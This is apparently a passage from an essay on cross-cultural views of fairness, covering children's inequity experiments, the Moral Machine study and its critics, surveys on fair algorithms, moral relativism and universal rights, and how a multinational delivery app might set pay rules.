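In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015), Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues studied when in childhood such differences appear. They tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States.

Two children sat facing each other, and the experimenter offered a division of small food treats. One child could accept it, or reject it so that neither got anything. Equal offers gave each child one treat. Unequal offers gave some of the deciding children one treat and their partner four, and for the rest these amounts were reversed. The deciding child would lose at least one treat by rejecting any offer, so a child who rejected unequal offers more often than equal ones was giving up treats to avoid inequality.

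In all seven societies, children came to reject offers that gave them less than the other child, by the age of 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada but only by about 10 in Mexico. Children in only three countries, the United States, Canada and Uganda, also rejected offers that gave them more than the other child, and they began to do so several years later.

The shared reaction may be about status rather than fairness, since a child who cares about status may also prefer having nothing to seeing a rival get more. Blake and colleagues consider this explanation as plausible as an early sense of fairness. They also suggest that Western teachers and researchers who often visited the Ugandan schools may have influenced the pupils there. Both possibilities make it harder to conclude that a dislike of unfairness is universal and generosity is cultural.

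The samples were small, with about 60 children per country making decisions for each kind of inequality. The children in each country came from a single locality or group of villages, such as Boston in the United States and a Maya community of 500 people in Mexico. Children who did not reject an advantage by age 15 may do so as adults. The food could also have affected the results, since *Reward type influences adults’ rejections of inequality* reports that the kind of reward affects how adults behave in a task designed for children. However, Blake and colleagues compared treats of higher and lower value within societies and found the same pattern.

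*Fair or Unfair?* describes a study by the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH) in which adults in Norway and Shanghai divided rewards between children. Those in Shanghai accepted more inequality and agreed more strongly that children should learn that life is not always fair. In both places, the more strongly people held this belief, the more inequality they allowed. Some of the Chinese respondents who let a lottery winner keep everything may therefore accept the result as a fact of life without thinking it just.

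### The Moral Machine

The best-known international study of machine ethics is *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups differed in features such as size, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. About 2.3 million people took part, according to Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*, and they made about 40 million choices in 233 countries and territories.

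Across the world, people tended to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences differed between three clusters of countries, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan and several mainly Muslim countries. People in countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. MIT News reported that the researchers found no marked differences by age, education, sex, income, politics or religion, but larger ones between the clusters.

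The forty million choices did not come from a representative sample. People found the site online, and the 491,921 who described themselves, about one in five, were mostly young, male and educated. In a country where few people are online, the respondents may resemble students abroad more than their own neighbours. Such a sample could make countries look more alike than they are, or create false differences if the site attracted different kinds of people in different places.

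The dilemmas also forced people to discriminate. Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?* summarises an experiment by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, who added the option of treating both groups equally and found that most people chose it. Awad and colleagues replied that the result depended on wording, because one could describe the same option as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. When Bigman and Gray used less attractive wording, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. A car that treats everyone equally also needs a further rule for where to steer, such as staying in lane or choosing at random.

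Other critics object to the dilemmas themselves. Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that they misstate the question self-driving cars raise. For example, a driver in a dilemma makes one choice, while a manufacturer sets a policy for all its cars. Real crashes are also uncertain. As The Conversation's *What do we want driverless cars to do in unavoidable fatal crashes?* points out, a car may be unable to distinguish a child from a small adult or predict whether a swerve will work. Choosing to save a child rather than a pensioner doesn't show whether someone thinks a 10% risk to the child is worse than a 60% risk to the pensioner.

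The study is therefore decent evidence that moral intuitions vary by region, but a poor guide to programming a self-driving car. Respondents also tended to spare higher-status people, such as executives, over homeless people. The researchers did not endorse valuing some people above others, and in 2017 a German government commission had already ruled out choosing victims by personal features such as age.

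### Judgements about algorithms

Researchers who asked people directly about fair algorithms have found sharp disagreement within one country. For *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,193 American residents online. About half read about software that recommended job applicants for interviews, and the rest about software that recommended defendants for bail.

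Some participants learned that the software treated everyone the same whatever their group. Others learned that, among people with similar records, it favoured members of groups that had historically suffered discrimination (an "affirmative" algorithm), and still others that it favoured members of historically favoured groups (a "discriminatory" one). A control group learned nothing about whom it favoured. The descriptions did not name any race or sex or use the words "affirmative" and "discriminatory".

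Participants of every political leaning rated equal treatment highly, and on average they gave low ratings to software that favoured the privileged. They disagreed about affirmative software. In the hiring study, more liberal participants trusted and supported it more, and in the bail study, non-white participants judged it more favourably than white participants did. The paper's summary overstates how general these divisions were, since politics had a significant effect only in the hiring study and race only in the bail study.

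Lima and colleagues suggest that people disagree because they have different beliefs about who is marginalised. Liberal participants did name more marginalised groups. But telling some participants about past and present discrimination in hiring or bail before asking for their views made no significant difference. Either the participants did not believe what they read or their disagreement was not only about facts. The affirmative software only favoured one of two similar candidates, and an Indian college that gives a reserved place to a candidate with lower marks might have met more opposition.

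There is less evidence from other countries. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, designed a survey in Bangla and English about ride-sharing, beauty filters, targeted advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants. They planned to recruit 450 to 500 people in Bangladesh, at least a quarter of them from rural areas. The paper's conclusion mentions preliminary findings, including concern about bias and a wish for more control, but gives no figures. The researchers were still collecting data in August 2025, so the survey cannot yet show whether Bangladeshis judge algorithms differently from Americans. A better test would present the same algorithmic decision to representative samples in many countries, as Almås and colleagues did with pay.

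Developers who ask a language model what people in another country think may get misleading answers. In 2023 Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model questions from two international opinion surveys. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked it to answer as someone from a particular country would, its answers moved closer to those of people there but sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably make its answers more like those of that language's speakers. Newer models may do better, but a model that matches each country's average answer would still leave out the disagreement within that country.

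### From disagreement to relativism

Moral relativists hold that a practice can be fair or unfair only by the standards of a particular society. Whether the experiments support this view depends on what people disagree about.

Some disagreements concern facts, and better information could narrow them. In the survey that Bechert and Osberg used, 71% of Americans and 66% of Norwegians agreed that income differences in their country were too large. Incomes are much more unequal in the United States, so an American and a Norwegian who wanted the same distribution could give opposite answers. Two people may also agree that hard work deserves a reward but disagree about taxing the rich, because one thinks the rich earned their money and the other thinks they inherited it.

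People may also share a principle but give it different weights. Almås and colleagues used a simple model of the bystander's choice to separate these cases. In the model, *m* is the amount she thinks the losing worker should get, and *β* is the weight she gives to fairness relative to the money that sharing destroys. When sharing is costly, she gives the loser:

**m × β/(β + 1)**

Suppose two people both think the loser should get $2. One has a *β* of 1 and gives $1, while the other has a *β* of 9 and gives $1.80. They agree about what is fair, but the second is willing to give up more money for it. A third person, who thinks the winner should keep everything, disagrees with them about what is fair. That person has an *m* of zero and gives nothing, whatever their *β*.

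In the early results, countries varied much less in their response to cost than in their views about luck. Respondents in Norway and China therefore seem to have a real moral disagreement, unless they understood "luck" differently.

Even a real disagreement between societies about what is fair does not prove that there is no common standard. The philosopher James Rachels pointed out that societies have disagreed about the shape of the earth, and nobody concludes that it has no shape. A relativist can reply that measurements settle geographical disputes, while people can still disagree about morality when they agree on every fact. J. L. Mackie argued that the best explanation is that moral codes reflect ways of life rather than better or worse perceptions of a moral truth.

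Mackie's argument is stronger than simply pointing out disagreement, but it does not make each culture the authority on fairness. If disagreement between Norway and China rules out a shared standard, disagreement among Norwegians should rule out a Norwegian one. The experiments also found a good deal of agreement. People across the world accept more inequality when someone has earned it, and most think the pay gap between chairmen and factory workers should be far smaller than it is in large American companies. Agreement does not prove that a view is right either, as Moral Machine participants' preference for sparing executives suggests.

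### Local standards and universal rights

Even someone who rejects relativism has practical reasons to use local standards of fairness. People in a country know facts that foreign developers miss, such as who shares a phone and what a surname reveals. They also have to live with the decisions, and may see even a sensible rule as illegitimate if they had no part in making it. Almås and colleagues found that people's views of fairness help explain how much their governments redistribute. A company that replaced those views with its own would override some choices voters had made.

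In 1947 the board of the American Anthropological Association made a similar objection to human rights, warning that a universal declaration might express only the values of Western Europe and America. The association reversed its position in 1999 and endorsed human rights. Non-Western delegates had also helped write the declaration. Hansa Mehta of India, for example, had its first article changed from "all men" to "all human beings".

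The strongest argument for universal rights is that they give people something to appeal to when their own society treats them badly. South Africa abstained when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but its Black majority had almost no say in choosing the government that made that decision. Dalits who take complaints about caste to UN bodies likewise reject the claim that a local hierarchy is simply their culture.

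Elites' views of fairness can also differ from the public's. In experiments with the same kind of choice between two workers, American MBA students left more inequality when luck had decided the payment (an average Gini of 0.43) than the American public did (0.29). A company that asked its local managers what their country considered fair might therefore get an answer closer to the students' view than to the public's.

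Universal rights are usually too general to settle a dispute about software. For example, supporters and opponents of reservations can appeal to the same right to equal treatment. Governments and companies can also present their preferences as universal. Rights are most useful for ruling out serious wrongs, such as denying food to someone because a fingerprint scan failed, and less useful for choosing between measures of error.

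### Serving many countries with one system

Suppose a company runs a delivery app in Norway, China and India. The app assigns orders at random, so some riders earn more than others through luck, and the company has to decide whether to even out their pay.

The app could follow local standards, sharing out the gains in Norway but not in China. This would suit most riders in each country if they judge their own pay as participants judged the two workers' pay. But the remaining riders would still have to accept a rule they consider unfair, and a national average is weak evidence of what riders want. Local majorities may also prefer discrimination. If many customers refused food from Dalit riders, an app that followed their wishes would help exclude those riders from work.

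A common minimum would protect every rider from the worst outcomes. The company could guarantee a basic hourly wage, explain how the app assigns orders, ban discrimination by caste, race or sex, and let riders appeal to a person who can reverse a decision. Above that minimum, each country could have its own rules. Choosing the minimum is difficult because a weak one changes little and a demanding one may impose the views of whoever wrote it. The minimum can also conflict with local law, for example if checking for discrimination requires the company to record a trait that a country bars it from collecting.

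The company could also let riders help make the rules. They would know about problems that managers overlook, such as the time lost waiting for an order that never comes. But the riders who attend meetings are likely to be those who have time and confidence and speak the right language, and anyone who has already quit because of the app will be absent. An online vote would reach more people, but the voters could be as unrepresentative as the Moral Machine's participants. A majority of riders might also vote to keep an advantage over a minority.

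Consultation also matters little if the company can ignore the result. Amsterdam, for example, went ahead with its welfare pilot even though its Participation Council wanted the project stopped. Before consulting riders, the company would have to decide which choices they can change and whether they can reject the system, or they would have no real influence.
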